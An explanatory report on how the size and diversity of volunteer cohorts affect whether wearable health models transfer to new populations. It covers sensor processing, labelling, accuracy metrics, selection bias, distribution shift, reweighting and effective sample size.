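# How dataset size and diversity affect whether wearable health models work on new populations

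## How wearable health models are built and tested

Wearable health models estimate aspects of a person's health from the sensors in a watch, ring, fitness band or phone. Some estimate quantities close to what the sensors measure, such as pulse rate or daily steps. Others make less direct inferences, such as sleep stage, an irregular heart rhythm, diabetes or depression. Developers fit nearly all of these models to data from a volunteer cohort (the people who chose to join a study) and then offer them to a target population (the people who will wear the device). A model transfers if it keeps its accuracy on people, countries or devices absent from its training data. Transfer depends partly on the number and diversity of the volunteers, but also on extensive data processing before any health prediction.

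### From the wrist to one minute of data

Most wrist devices sense the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). A diode shines light, usually green, into the skin, and a detector beside it measures how much returns. Hibbing and Khan explain in *Raw Photoplethysmography as an Enhancement for Research-Grade Wearable Activity Monitors* (2024) that haemoglobin in the blood and melanin in the skin absorb light. Other tissue scatters it back. Each pulse briefly adds blood under the sensor, so the reading dips. These dips form a small wave on top of a steady baseline.

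*Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) describes how software turns that wave into a pulse rate. The software filters out slow drift and fast noise, subtracts the effects of movement where it can, and rejects poor-quality stretches. Then it looks for beats, for example by accepting a peak only if it exceeds a threshold that adapts to the recent signal. The time between consecutive beats is the inter-beat interval, and an interval of 800 milliseconds gives a pulse rate of 60,000 / 800 = 75 beats per minute.

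Movement is the main source of interference when a watch measures heart rate. Walking at 110 steps a minute shakes the watch about 1.8 times a second, the same frequency as a pulse of 110 beats a minute. Hibbing and Khan call the resulting confusion between the two signals "signal crossover", and it is one reason wrist devices measure heart rate less accurately during exercise.

Wearables count steps using an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, often 100 times a second. *Self-Supervised Machine Learning to Characterize Step Counts from Wrist-Worn Accelerometers* (Small, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open method. A classifier first decides whether each ten-second window contains walking. In the walking windows, the software combines the three axes into one magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), subtracts 1 g for gravity and smooths the result. It then counts a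 peak as a step only if it is tall enough, narrow enough and far enough from the last one. The developers chose those limits by minimising error on their own participants, so what the software counts as a step depends on how a few dozen people walked.

The device then compresses this data. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fitbit and Pixel watches compute heart rate every second, average it over each minute, and count steps per minute. The watch records 34 such features for each minute and does not keep the raw signal, which saves battery and storage. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's behaviour model, which uses 27 measures summarised by the hour. These summaries make weeks of data manageable but lose beat-to-beat and sub-second detail.

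A metric such as "minutes of deep sleep" is itself the output of an algorithm that developers tuned and checked on particular people, often only a few. A 2026 scoping review, *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, found 186 studies that had checked consumer PPG measurements, with a median of 30 participants. If an algorithm is inaccurate for some group of wearers, its errors carry over into every later model that uses its output.

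### Training with labels and without them

The older way to get from minute-level features to a health prediction is supervised learning. Developers collect sensor data from participants whose condition they know, and the known condition is the label. They boil each person's data down to a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on (average night-time heart rate, say, or the regularity of the daily rhythm) and fit a formula that links the list to the label. For a yes-or-no outcome a common choice is logistic regression:

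p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))

Here p is the estimated probability of the condition. Training adjusts b and the weights w until p is high for participants who have the condition and low for those who do not.

The newer approach starts with pretraining, in which a large neural network is trained on unlabelled recordings using a task made from the recordings themselves. Google's SensorFM (Narayanswamy and colleagues) receives a day of data with many 20-minute patches hidden and has to fill them in. Its training error is the average squared difference between the filled-in and true values, counted only where the watch had measured something. Apple's model is trained on a contrastive task, in which the network must give two weeks from the same person similar codes and weeks from different people dissimilar ones. Both tasks produce an encoder, which turns a stretch of sensor data into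 a list of numbers called an embedding. A foundation model is a large model of this kind that developers adapt to many tasks.

Adapting a pretrained encoder to a new outcome can take little computation. Developers freeze the encoder, run the labelled participants' data through it, and fit a probe to the resulting embeddings. A probe is a small model, often linear, that predicts one outcome. SensorFM's developers averaged each person's embeddings over all available days, appended the standard deviations, and compressed the result to 50 numbers. They then applied the logistic formula above, or a linear formula for quantities such as age.

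How much these large models improve on supervised learning is not yet settled. Narayanswamy and colleagues found that probes on SensorFM beat hand-made features on 34 of 35 tasks. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt comparable models on open data from 11,894 people and found that carefully tuned classical methods were still highly competitive. Part of the disagreement may come from the baselines, since Google used simple linear models and *OpenMHC* included tuned decision trees (XGBoost).

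### Why labels are scarce

A watch collects sensor data automatically, even while its owner sleeps, but labelling that data takes effort. A blood test requires a fasting visit to a laboratory, and a sleep-stage label requires a night with electrodes on the scalp and an expert to score the recording. Questionnaires are easier to collect, but people have to answer them at the right time, and nobody can go back and ask how a participant felt on a given day two years ago. Liu and McDuff (2026), in *SensorFM*, call labels essentially impossible to gather retrospectively. Annotators also can't label wearable data by looking at it, as they can with photographs. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, cite the unintuitive nature of raw sensor streams as a reason annotation is so costly. To label steps, Small and colleagues had participants wear a foot-facing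 camera for about an hour, and two people then marked the steps in the video. This produced labelled data from 39 participants, for use with an encoder pretrained on accelerometer data from UK Biobank, a British cohort in which about 100,000 people wore a wrist sensor for a week.

SensorFM shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. Its pretraining cohort has 5,020,000 people, and its labelled cohorts together have 13,985. Fewer still have labels for any single outcome. The study that supplied the blood tests enrolled 4,416 people. Of these, 1,655 had complete data and 778 had a usable value for HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar. There were therefore roughly 6,500 people in pretraining for each person with an HbA1c label. Of the 778, 86 (about 11%) met the threshold for pre-diabetes.

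So describing a model as "trained on five million people" can be accurate for the encoder but misleading for the diabetes prediction. The people in the pretraining and labeled datasets can also differ. SensorFM's pretraining data came from more than 100 countries, but its labels came only from the United States. Labels also vary in quality. In OpenMHC, participants reported their own medical conditions, and the labels don't include the date of diagnosis.

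### Measuring accuracy

For a yes-or-no condition, the basic measures all come from one table of counts. The table below covers 10,000 imaginary wearers, 2% of whom have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It uses figures from a 2025 meta-analysis of smartwatch electrocardiograms, cited in *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026).

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
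|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 172 | 588 | 760 |
| No alert | 28 | 9,212 | 9,240 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert (172 / 200 = 86%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who get no alert (9,212 / 9,800 = 94%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (172 / 760 = 23%), and it depends on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the same watch and algorithm were used on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the condition, there would be 860 true alerts and 540 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 61%.

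All three measures also depend on where the developer sets the threshold for an alert. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Suppose two people with the condition score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The person with the condition has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

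A model can have a high AUROC even when most of its positive results are wrong. El-Medany and colleagues describe a test, in 755 patients, of using smartwatch electrocardiograms to detect a weakly pumping heart. The AUROC was 0.934, but only 22 to 23% of positive results were correct. AUROC can also vary widely by chance when there are few cases. In SensorFM's labelled data, 2.3% of 1,524 people, or about 35, reported a cardiovascular diagnosis. The developers tested in five rounds, each on a different fifth of the participants, so each round had only about seven cases.

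For quantities such as age or blood sugar, researchers usually report the Pearson correlation r between predicted and true values, which ranges from −1 to 1. Correlation measures whether predictions have the right order and relative spacing, so a constant offset doesn't affect it. A model that underestimates everyone's age by exactly ten years still has r = 1, but its average error, in years or in percent, would show the mistake. A model can therefore have the same correlation or AUROC in a new population and still give wrong numbers or trigger alerts at the wrong threshold.

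### The ladder of tests

These measures mean little without knowing who was in the test. A population-level model is used only on people who contributed no training data, while a personalised model trains on, or adjusts to, some data from the person who uses it. The two therefore need different tests. Tests also differ in how much they change between training and use.

| Test | What is new | What it can expose |
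|---|---|---|
| New days from known people | The dates | Drift in a person's habits or health |
| New people from the same cohort | The individuals | Recognition of persons instead of conditions |
| A new cohort | Recruitment, protocol, often ages and health | Dependence on one study's volunteers and routines |
| A new country | Ways of life, health care, how common the condition is | Dependence on local patterns |
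| A new device | Sensor, filtering, definitions of features | Dependence on one manufacturer's processing |

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, showed that a model can appear much more accurate when it is tested on people whose data it was trained on. In their hypothetical example, four participants walk at constant speeds: two healthy people at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups, but if recordings of all four are in both the training and the test data, a model can score 100% by matching each speed to a person. The researchers found a similar effect in phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities. When they split the recordings at random, a classifier trained to tell the activities apart had an error of about 2%, even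 with only two people in the data. When they kept test people out of training, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7 and 9% with thirty. They also reviewed 62 published studies. The 28 that had split by recording had a median error of 5.6%, against 13% for those that had split by person.

Testing on people who are also in the training data is right for a personalised model, provided the test days come after the training days, but it is a mistake for a population-level model. Splitting by person avoids this mistake but has its own limits, as M. A. Little argued in a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017). One limit, shown in the table, is that the people held out for testing still joined the same study, usually for the same reasons and with the same devices.

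External validation means testing a model on data from a different study, place or population, such as a new cohort or country. *Temporal Step Supervision for Robust Step Counting from Wearable Accelerometers* (Zhang, Lago and Nguyen, 2026) used two small cohorts with video-checked steps: Clemson, where 30 people performed set walking tasks, and OxWalk, where 39 people went about their ordinary day. On new people from OxWalk, a pretrained step counter was off by an average of 13.96% when adapted on other OxWalk participants and 24.85% when adapted on Clemson. For a second model, without pretraining, the error rose from 17.38% to 28.75%. The error rose much less when models adapted on OxWalk were tested on Clemson, by roughly two percentage points for the pretrained counter and four for the other.

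The two cohorts are close in size, so the number of participants hardly explains the asymmetry. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the narrower range of movement in the Clemson recordings. Pretraining on UK Biobank did not prevent the loss, and a simple rule-based counter that needs no training data scored 17.28% on OxWalk, better than either Clemson model. As in most external validations, the walkers, sensors and activities all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

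Wearable health models need to be tested separately on different devices. El-Medany and colleagues warn that success on an outside dataset does not establish that a model works on other hardware, since both datasets may come from similar sensors. Device test results can also become outdated because manufacturers change firmware and algorithms. Hibbing and Khan note that manufacturers sometimes do this without announcing it.

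The order of the ladder is only a rough guide to difficulty. A model may do better on healthy forty-year-olds in another country with the same watch than on eighty-year-olds in the next town. But the ladder shows how little a headline accuracy figure usually covers. SensorFM, Apple's behaviour model and the OpenMHC benchmark all base their main results on the second rung, new people from the cohorts that supplied the training labels. Narayanswamy and colleagues state that transfer to other makers' devices is not guaranteed. A prospective user needs to know how far up the ladder a model stays accurate, and which features of the training data (the number of people, their ages and countries, the devices they wore) determine where it fails.

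## Who volunteers for wearable studies and how this shifts the data

To contribute data to a wearable study, a person must buy or accept a device, be invited to the study or find it, consent, keep wearing the device and, for most health predictions, answer questions or give blood. Some people drop out at every step, and they usually differ from those who continue. The remaining volunteers can be a small and unusual fraction of the population the researchers hoped to describe.

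### Owning a device, getting an invitation, consenting

Many studies recruit people who already own the device. *Modeling personalized heart rate response to exercise and environmental factors* lists the entry rules of the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which supplied the data for Apple's behaviour model. Volunteers were unpaid and had to be adults living in the United States who owned an Apple Watch and an iPhone and shared neither with anyone else. Google's studies had similar rules. Narayanswamy and colleagues took their blood-test labels from Fitbit owners who had at least three months of past data and had used the device on at least 75% of those days, which excluded people who wear a tracker only occasionally.

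A phone-and-watch study can lose most of its potential participants even when researchers already know them well. *Step Count, Self-reported Physical Activity, and Predicted 5-Year Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* drew on the Framingham Heart Study, an American community study that began in 1948. Staff examined 3,521 people at the research centre, and 1,948 of them had a compatible iPhone, consented and enrolled. Of those, 1,185 used an Apple Watch and returned step data. The researchers then excluded 244 who had worn the watch for 30 days or fewer, which left 941, or 27% of the original group. The figures don't separate people without a compatible phone from people who declined.

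UK Biobank avoided the ownership problem by giving its participants a sensor, but other factors still affected who took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, report that the organisers invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within 25 miles of an assessment centre, and that 5.5% took part. *Systemic Inflammation Is Associated With Future Risk of Fatal Infection* reports that participation was higher among people aged 60 and over (9%) than among those aged 40 to 44 (3%), and higher in the least deprived areas (8.3%) than in the most deprived (3.1%).

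The accelerometer study then selected from this group again. *Inference for the Extended Functional Cox Model* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that UK Biobank invited 236,519 of its 502,520 members between 2013 and 2015 to wear a wrist sensor for a week. The invitees were on average younger than the rest of the cohort and rated their health as better. About 44% of them (103,700) agreed. UK Biobank's staff judged 96,536 of the recordings good enough to use, and Cui and colleagues analysed 93,370 after applying a stricter rule on wear time. That is about 1% of the 9.2 million people originally invited to join UK Biobank. Older people had been more likely to join, so the two rounds of selection shifted the age mix in opposite directions, but both favoured healthier people.

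Studies also lose volunteers at several stages after they first consent. OpenMHC comes from My Heart Counts, an app that any English-speaking adult with a suitable iPhone could download. Schuetz and colleagues report that 65,335 people gave preliminary consent. Of these, 5,449 never verified an email address, 7,488 withdrew, and 35,405 stayed enrolled but shared no passive sensor data. Another 5,099 shared sensor data but didn't agree to its release to researchers worldwide. The public dataset therefore covers 11,894 people, or 18% of those who gave preliminary consent.

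### Wearing it, staying, supplying labels

Half of those 11,894 people contributed less than a week of data. Many models need more, and developers usually set a minimum. In OpenMHC's weekly format, a week counts only if it has at least five days with an estimated 12 hours of wear each. When Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues (2026) automatically captioned the weekly data in *TIMECAP*, they had data from 2,081 people, who had contributed an average of 437 days each. The median for the whole dataset is 8 days.

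A wear-time rule also limits who can use the finished model. Schuetz and colleagues' rebuilt version of Apple's behaviour model needs weeks of dense data. For 62.7% of the predictions in their test, the participant had no such data, so the researchers used the output of a simple linear model instead.

The largest body of evidence on dropout comes from Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, who pooled eight American app studies with 109,914 participants. Over the first 12 weeks, participants stayed active for a median of 5.5 days across the studies, and more than half stopped within a week. Some groups stayed much longer than others:

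- People aged 60 or over stayed a median of 7 days, and people aged 17 to 49 stayed 2 to 3 days.
- People who had the disease under study stayed 13 days, and people without it stayed 6.
- In the two studies that took referrals, patients whose clinician had referred them stayed 44 days. Patients who had found the study themselves stayed 4.
- The one study that paid participants kept them for 26 days, the longest of the eight. It was also a randomised trial for people with depression, so payment may not be the whole explanation.

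Men and women stayed in the studies for about the same length of time. Hispanic, Asian and Black participants made up a larger share of the people who used the apps least. The studies had also recruited too few people from these groups. In the typical study, the share of Hispanic participants was 8.1 percentage points below the 2010 census figure, and the share of Black participants was 9.2 points below. The cohorts were therefore less diverse than the population at enrolment, and became less diverse afterwards.

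Pratap and colleagues measured how long people kept doing tasks in an app. Wearing a watch takes less effort, and people keep sharing passive data for longer. Truslow, Spillane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding activity and physiology at scale*, followed 82,809 people in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. A year after enrolling, 34% had permanently stopped sharing "Stand Hour" data, which the watch records automatically. Over the same year, the response rate to a monthly stress survey fell from 70% to 32%, so the study lost survey labels faster than sensor data. Truslow and colleagues also report that dropout increased the cohort's initial recruitment bias.

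Dropout can skew the data for a depression model if depressed people are more likely to leave. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* describes a multinational study of 614 people with phones and Fitbits. The least engaged group scored 4 points higher than the most engaged on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, and was five years younger. Of the people who stopped answering surveys after eight weeks, 44.6% kept sharing Fitbit data for another 42 weeks on average, which left long stretches of sensor data without labels.

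*Digital health interventions for all*, a review of who takes part in digital health research, also lists poorer health at the outset among the predictors of dropout, along with younger age, less education and lower income. This seems to conflict with Pratap and colleagues' finding that people with the disease stay longer, but both can be true. A diagnosis gives people a reason to be interested in a study, while severe symptoms make it harder to keep taking part. A cohort could therefore include many people with the disease, most of them with mild cases.

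Different labels also come from different groups of participants. In Apple's study, about 80% of participants submitted a medical history, but only about 10% shared records from a hospital or doctor. In SensorFM's labelled data, 1,524 people are labelled as having or not having diabetes, and 360 as having or not having high blood pressure.

### Who is in the main cohorts

The table compares the main cohorts with the general population. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* supplies the British census row and the age figures for UK Biobank, and *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank Experience of Pain* supplies the other UK Biobank figures. The UK Biobank figures cover all participants, not just those who wore sensors. Narayanswamy and colleagues give the figures for SensorFM, the US population and All of Us, an American health research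 programme that includes Fitbit data from more than 30,000 people. They do not state whether their All of Us percentages cover the whole programme or only the Fitbit wearers.

| Cohort | People | Age | Female | White | Black | Hispanic | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 502,411 | mean 59.5 in 2011 | 54.4% | 94.1% | 1.6% | not a category | in the total |
| British census, people eligible for UK Biobank | – | mean 55.9 in 2011 | 50.8% | – | – | – | – |
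| All of Us | over 30,000 with Fitbit data | 36% aged 60+ | 63.8% | 54.7% | 15.4% | 14.4% | in the total |
| Apple Heart and Movement | 82,809 | mean 39.3 | 25.2% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 11.3% | in the total |
| OpenMHC | 11,894 | mean 41.9 | 22.9% | 82.4% | 2.9% | 5.2% | left out |
| SensorFM, pretraining | 5,020,000 | 24% aged 60+ | 58.6% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | in the total |
| SensorFM, labelled | 13,985 | 14% aged 60+ | 61.5% | 78.9% | 4.0% | 5.5% | in the total |
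| US population | – | 28% of adults aged 60+ | about 50% | 57.8% | 12.1% | 18.7% | in the total |

Two of the American figures needed correcting. Narayanswamy and colleagues give 18.7% for Black Americans and 12.1% for Hispanic Americans, but they appear to have swapped the two, because the census gaps in Pratap and colleagues' paper imply roughly 13% for Black Americans and 16% for Hispanic Americans in 2010. Narayanswamy and colleagues also include children in the total for their census age figures, so the table here gives the share of adults.

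The last column matters because the percentages have different denominators. OpenMHC's 82.4% is a share of the 3,769 people who reported their ethnicity. The other 68% of the cohort did not, and nobody knows whether they resemble those who did. SensorFM's 78.9% is a share of everyone, including 889 people of unknown ethnicity, and without them it rises to 84.2%. So the labelled SensorFM cohort looks slightly more diverse than OpenMHC in the table, but is slightly less diverse when only people of known ethnicity are counted. Disease rates have the same problem. Truslow and colleagues report that 4.8% of their cohort had diabetes and 26% had depression, but those percentages include the fifth of participants who never submitted a medical history. Among people who did, the rates are 6.0% and 32%.

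The sex ratio in wearable datasets differs between devices and changes over time. The two Apple-based cohorts are about three-quarters male, while both SensorFM cohorts are about 60% female, which Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute to women buying Fitbits more often. In OpenMHC, men made up 84.9% of the people who first answered a survey in 2015 but only 58.5% of those who first did so in 2022. The 2022 group hardly affects the total because it has only 135 people with a recorded sex, compared with 4,873 in 2015. Apple trained its behaviour model on a larger set of 161,855 people from its study, 62% of whom were men.

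SensorFM's pretraining cohort spans over 100 countries, while its labelled cohort comes only from the United States. Narayanswamy and colleagues write that the pretraining cohort skews white, but they cannot confirm this from their data because Google did not record ethnicity. In the labelled cohort, 4.0% of people were Black, about a third of the Black share of the US population, even though one of the three studies that supplied the labels set out to recruit more people from under-represented groups. The labelled cohort is also heavier, with 45.1% weighing more than 86 kilograms, compared with 29.9% of the pretraining cohort. The gap is widest in old age, with 104,315 people aged 80 or over in the pretraining cohort and 19 in the labelled cohort.

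### Three kinds of shift

Unrepresentative volunteers can mislead a model in several ways, which call for different remedies. Let x stand for what the model receives (sensor features, and perhaps age or sex) and y for the outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

A prediction model tries to learn p(y|x), the probability of an outcome y for people with given signals x. The distribution p(x|y) describes the signals that people with a given outcome produce. A distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution p(x, y) between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

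In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a step counter is trained on brisk walkers and then used by care home residents. Slow, shuffling movements become common, but any given wrist movement is as likely to be a step as before. The counter may still do badly because its training data included little slow walking.

In a prevalence shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, atrial fibrillation is more common among patients at a cardiology clinic than in the general public, but an irregular pulse looks the same on the sensor in both groups. The higher prevalence also changes p(y|x), because an irregular pulse is more likely to be a true case in the clinic.

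In a concept shift, the same signal means something different in the new population, for reasons other than a change in prevalence. A resting pulse of 50 usually indicates fitness in young volunteers, but in older heart patients it may result from beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. A fitness model trained on the young volunteers would therefore overestimate the patients' fitness. The kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If the developers had recorded medication and included it as an input, the same change could have been only a covariate shift, with more people taking beta-blockers.

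A little algebra connects these shifts to volunteering. Let S = 1 mean that a person got through all the steps into the training data. Then Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x, S = 1) = p(y|x) × p(S = 1|x, y) / p(S = 1|x)

If joining and staying depend only on x, the final fraction equals 1 and the cohort has the same p(y|x) as the population, however much its make-up differs. This is a covariate shift. If they depend only on y, p(x|y) stays the same and the result is a prevalence shift. If they depend on both x and y, either or both of these conditional distributions can change.

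Dropout can bias a model when it depends on the outcome being predicted, such as depression. Suppose 30% of people with a certain pattern of late nights and few steps are depressed. If 40% of the depressed and 60% of the others stay in the study, the depressed share among those who remain is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42) = 22%. A model that fits these data perfectly will estimate the risk for new users with the pattern at 22% instead of 30%, and more data from the same study will not correct the error.

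### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

Odds make it quick to calculate how positive predictive value changes with prevalence. If a watch detects atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, someone with the condition is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely to get an alert as someone without it. The odds that an alert is correct are therefore 18 times the odds of having the condition before the alert.

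At 2% prevalence, the odds of having the condition before the test are 2 to 98. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises them to 18 × 2/98 = 0.37, a positive predictive value of 27%. At 10% prevalence, the odds before the test are 10 to 90, and the same result raises them to 18 × 10/90 = 2, a positive predictive value of 67%. The AUROC is the same in both cases.

When only prevalence has changed, a developer can correct the model simply by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds to the constant b in the logistic formula for a probability. If prevalence rises from 2% to 10%, the developer adds ln((10/90) / (2/98)) = 1.69. This requires knowing the prevalence in the target population, but not collecting sensor data from it.

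A published predictive value depends on how common the condition being detected is among the people studied. The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 volunteers and notified those whose watch repeatedly found an irregular pulse. *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research* gives a positive predictive value of 84% for these notifications and 71% for a single irregular recording. An 84% chance is odds of 5.25 to 1. In a younger group with half the odds of having the condition, those odds would fall to about 2.6 to 1, so the notifications would be right about 72% of the time, assuming the watch worked equally well for that group.

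Rates of illness among volunteers often differ from those in the public, and serious illness is usually less common. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank*, 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population, although the participants were about 3.5 years older. *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* cites participants' death rates at ages 70 to 74 as 46.2% below the general population's. But a study can also attract people who have the condition it examines. In SensorFM's labelled data, 29.2% of those who completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire scored 10 or more.

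The simple repair of changing b may not be enough for such cohorts, because it cannot correct for a difference in sensitivity. If people with severe disease stay away and those with mild disease join, the cases produce different signals too, which changes the detector's sensitivity. A detector trained on mild cases might find severe ones easier to spot, or might miss them because severe illness looks different on the sensor.

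### Reweighting the volunteers

When the problem is a covariate shift, a developer can count some volunteers more than others. The importance weight for a person with features x is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Multiplying each volunteer's error by w(x) during training or testing gives, on average, the error in the target population. This works because p_train(x) × w(x) = p_target(x), so the weighted volunteers have the target population's mix of features, and because p(y|x) is assumed to be the same in both groups.

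*Reweighting UK Biobank* weighted the whole cohort, using census records to estimate how unlikely each kind of person was to take part. Weighting lowered the mean age in 2011 from 59.5 to 56.2, closing 92% of the gap with the eligible population, whose mean age was 55.9. It also lowered mean years of education from 13.6 to 12.9, closing 71% of the gap with the eligible population's 12.6. The census records both age and education, but weights based on it cannot balance traits it does not record, such as how much someone worries about their heart or enjoys looking at their sleep score.

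Weighting also has a drawback, which SensorFM's labelled cohort illustrates. The table below shows the weights that would match the cohort's age distribution to that of American adults, excluding the 158 people of unknown age.

| Age | Labelled cohort | US adults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 40.4% | 38.6% | 0.95 |
| 40–59 | 45.6% | 33.0% | 0.72 |
| 60–79 | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1.68 |
| 80 and over | 0.14% | 5.2% | 38 |

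Each of the 19 oldest people would have to count as 38 people. If two of them happened to be unusually fit, the model would treat their fitness as typical of old age. The loss of precision from weighting is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. This is the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of about the same precision. Here weighting reduces it from 13,827 to roughly 4,700, mostly because of the 19 oldest people.

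Weighting can't correct for people who are entirely absent from the cohort, a problem statisticians call missing support. The study that supplied SensorFM's blood tests accepted only people aged 21 to 80, so p_train(x) is zero for an 85-year-old. Calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no volunteer to apply it to. The model will still produce a prediction for the 85-year-old by extending the trend it found in younger people, and that prediction will look no different from the others.

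A dataset can also have too few people with a combination of characteristics, even when it seems to have enough with each one. If the 778 people with HbA1c labels in SensorFM had the same make-up as the whole labelled cohort, about 31 would be Black and about 108 would be 60 or over. If age and ethnicity were unrelated, about four would be both. Researchers could not learn much about older Black wearers from four people, however they weighted the data. They would need to recruit more, and supplying devices would let them include people who don't own one.

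### When an unrepresentative cohort does no harm

Epidemiologists have argued for years over whether cohorts need to be representative. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* reports UK Biobank's position that links between exposures and diseases can generalise widely even if the participants do not resemble the population. The selection formula above supports this if volunteering depends only on the model's inputs and the cohort has enough people of every relevant kind. In that case, p(y|x) is the same in the cohort as in the population, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn it. For example, a pulse-rate algorithm trained on wealthy volunteers would be no less accurate for other people if wealth does not affect how light returns from the skin.

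*Exploring health in the UK Biobank* also cites a comparison of the cohort with 18 others that had conventional response rates. Associations with risk factors had the same direction in UK Biobank and the other cohorts but differed in size. Such differences can arise when an effect is stronger in some people than in others. Suppose extra daily walking lowers the risk of a disease by 30% in people with heart trouble and by 10% in everyone else. The average reduction would be 11% in a cohort where 5% have heart trouble and 14% in a population where 20% do, and both figures would support the advice to walk more.

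A scientist who only wants to know whether walking helps can tolerate an error in the size of the effect. A watch that sends an alert when risk exceeds 10% needs an accurate estimate, because an error puts some people on the wrong side of the threshold. Models that only need to rank people are less affected, though a concept shift can make the ranking wrong too. *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* describes the size and direction of UK Biobank's volunteer bias as uncertain for its analysis of how well people's ratings of their health predict death.

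For a model like SensorFM, the conditions apply differently to the encoder and the probe. The encoder learns from signals alone, so its cohort has to cover the range of signals that users will produce, but volunteers with unusual rates of disease need not distort it much. Pretraining on more people improved SensorFM's predictions. The probe, however, learns p(y|x), which requires people with labels. The 104,315 people aged 80 or over in the pretraining data may have taught the encoder to recognise patterns in older people's overnight signals. But the probe has to learn how those patterns relate to diabetes or depression from the labelled cohort, which stops at 80 for the blood tests.

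## More participants or more data from each participant

Developers can enlarge a dataset by recruiting more people or by recording the same people for longer. Longer recording is usually cheaper, because a watch keeps collecting data once its owner has agreed to share it. Many wearable datasets therefore hold millions of recordings from only tens or hundreds of people. Developers cut these recordings into windows of a few seconds, minutes or hours, and the model treats each window as a separate example.

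### Why a million windows are not a million examples

Suppose a study collects 10,000 one-minute windows from each of 100 people to estimate a population's average resting heart rate. That makes a million windows, but someone with a slow resting pulse will have a slow pulse in nearly all of their windows. After a while, another window from the same person adds almost nothing to the estimate.

Statisticians split each reading into three parts: the average for the whole population, the person's usual deviation from that average, and the deviation of that particular window. The within-person correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. At r = 0, two windows from one person are no more alike than windows from two strangers. At r = 1, all of a person's windows have the same value. For N people with m windows each and a total variance of σ², the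 variance of the estimated average is

σ² × [r/N + (1 − r)/(Nm)]

Recording more windows per person shrinks (1 − r)/(Nm) towards zero, but only recruiting more people shrinks r/N. The average of n independent readings would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The table applies this formula to two studies that both collect 100,000 windows.

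| Within-person correlation r | 100 people, 1,000 windows each | 1,000 people, 100 windows each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,963 | 16,807 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1,980 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

At r = 0.5, the study with 100 people has about 200 effective examples, and the study with 1,000 people has about 1,980. Collecting a million windows from the same 100 people would still give only about 200, because n_eff cannot exceed N/r. Ignoring the correlation also makes results look far too precise. If single readings have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, the true standard error for the smaller study is 10/√200, or about 0.7 beats per minute, but an analyst who treated every window as independent would report 0.03.

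The formula is exact for estimating a mean if everyone contributes the same number of windows and all pairs of windows from one person are equally correlated. Real data don't meet the second condition, because windows a minute apart resemble each other more than windows a month apart. The formula is only a guide for a model that learns from data, because the model does more than compute an average. For example, an activity classifier learns how walking differs from sitting, and each person supplies examples of both. Comparing one person's walking with the same person's sitting cancels out much of that person's consistent difference from other people, so extra windows can stay useful for longer than the formula suggests.

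By contrast, a diabetes label is the same in every window from a given person, so r = 1 for the label. A hundred people supply 100 labels however long they wear the watch. The 778 people with an HbA1c value therefore gave SensorFM's probe 778 examples.

The formula applies more directly to test scores, since an error rate is a mean. Suppose developers test a model on 10,000 windows from each of ten people, and its errors on windows from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 100,000 test windows then give about the same precision as 100 independent windows.

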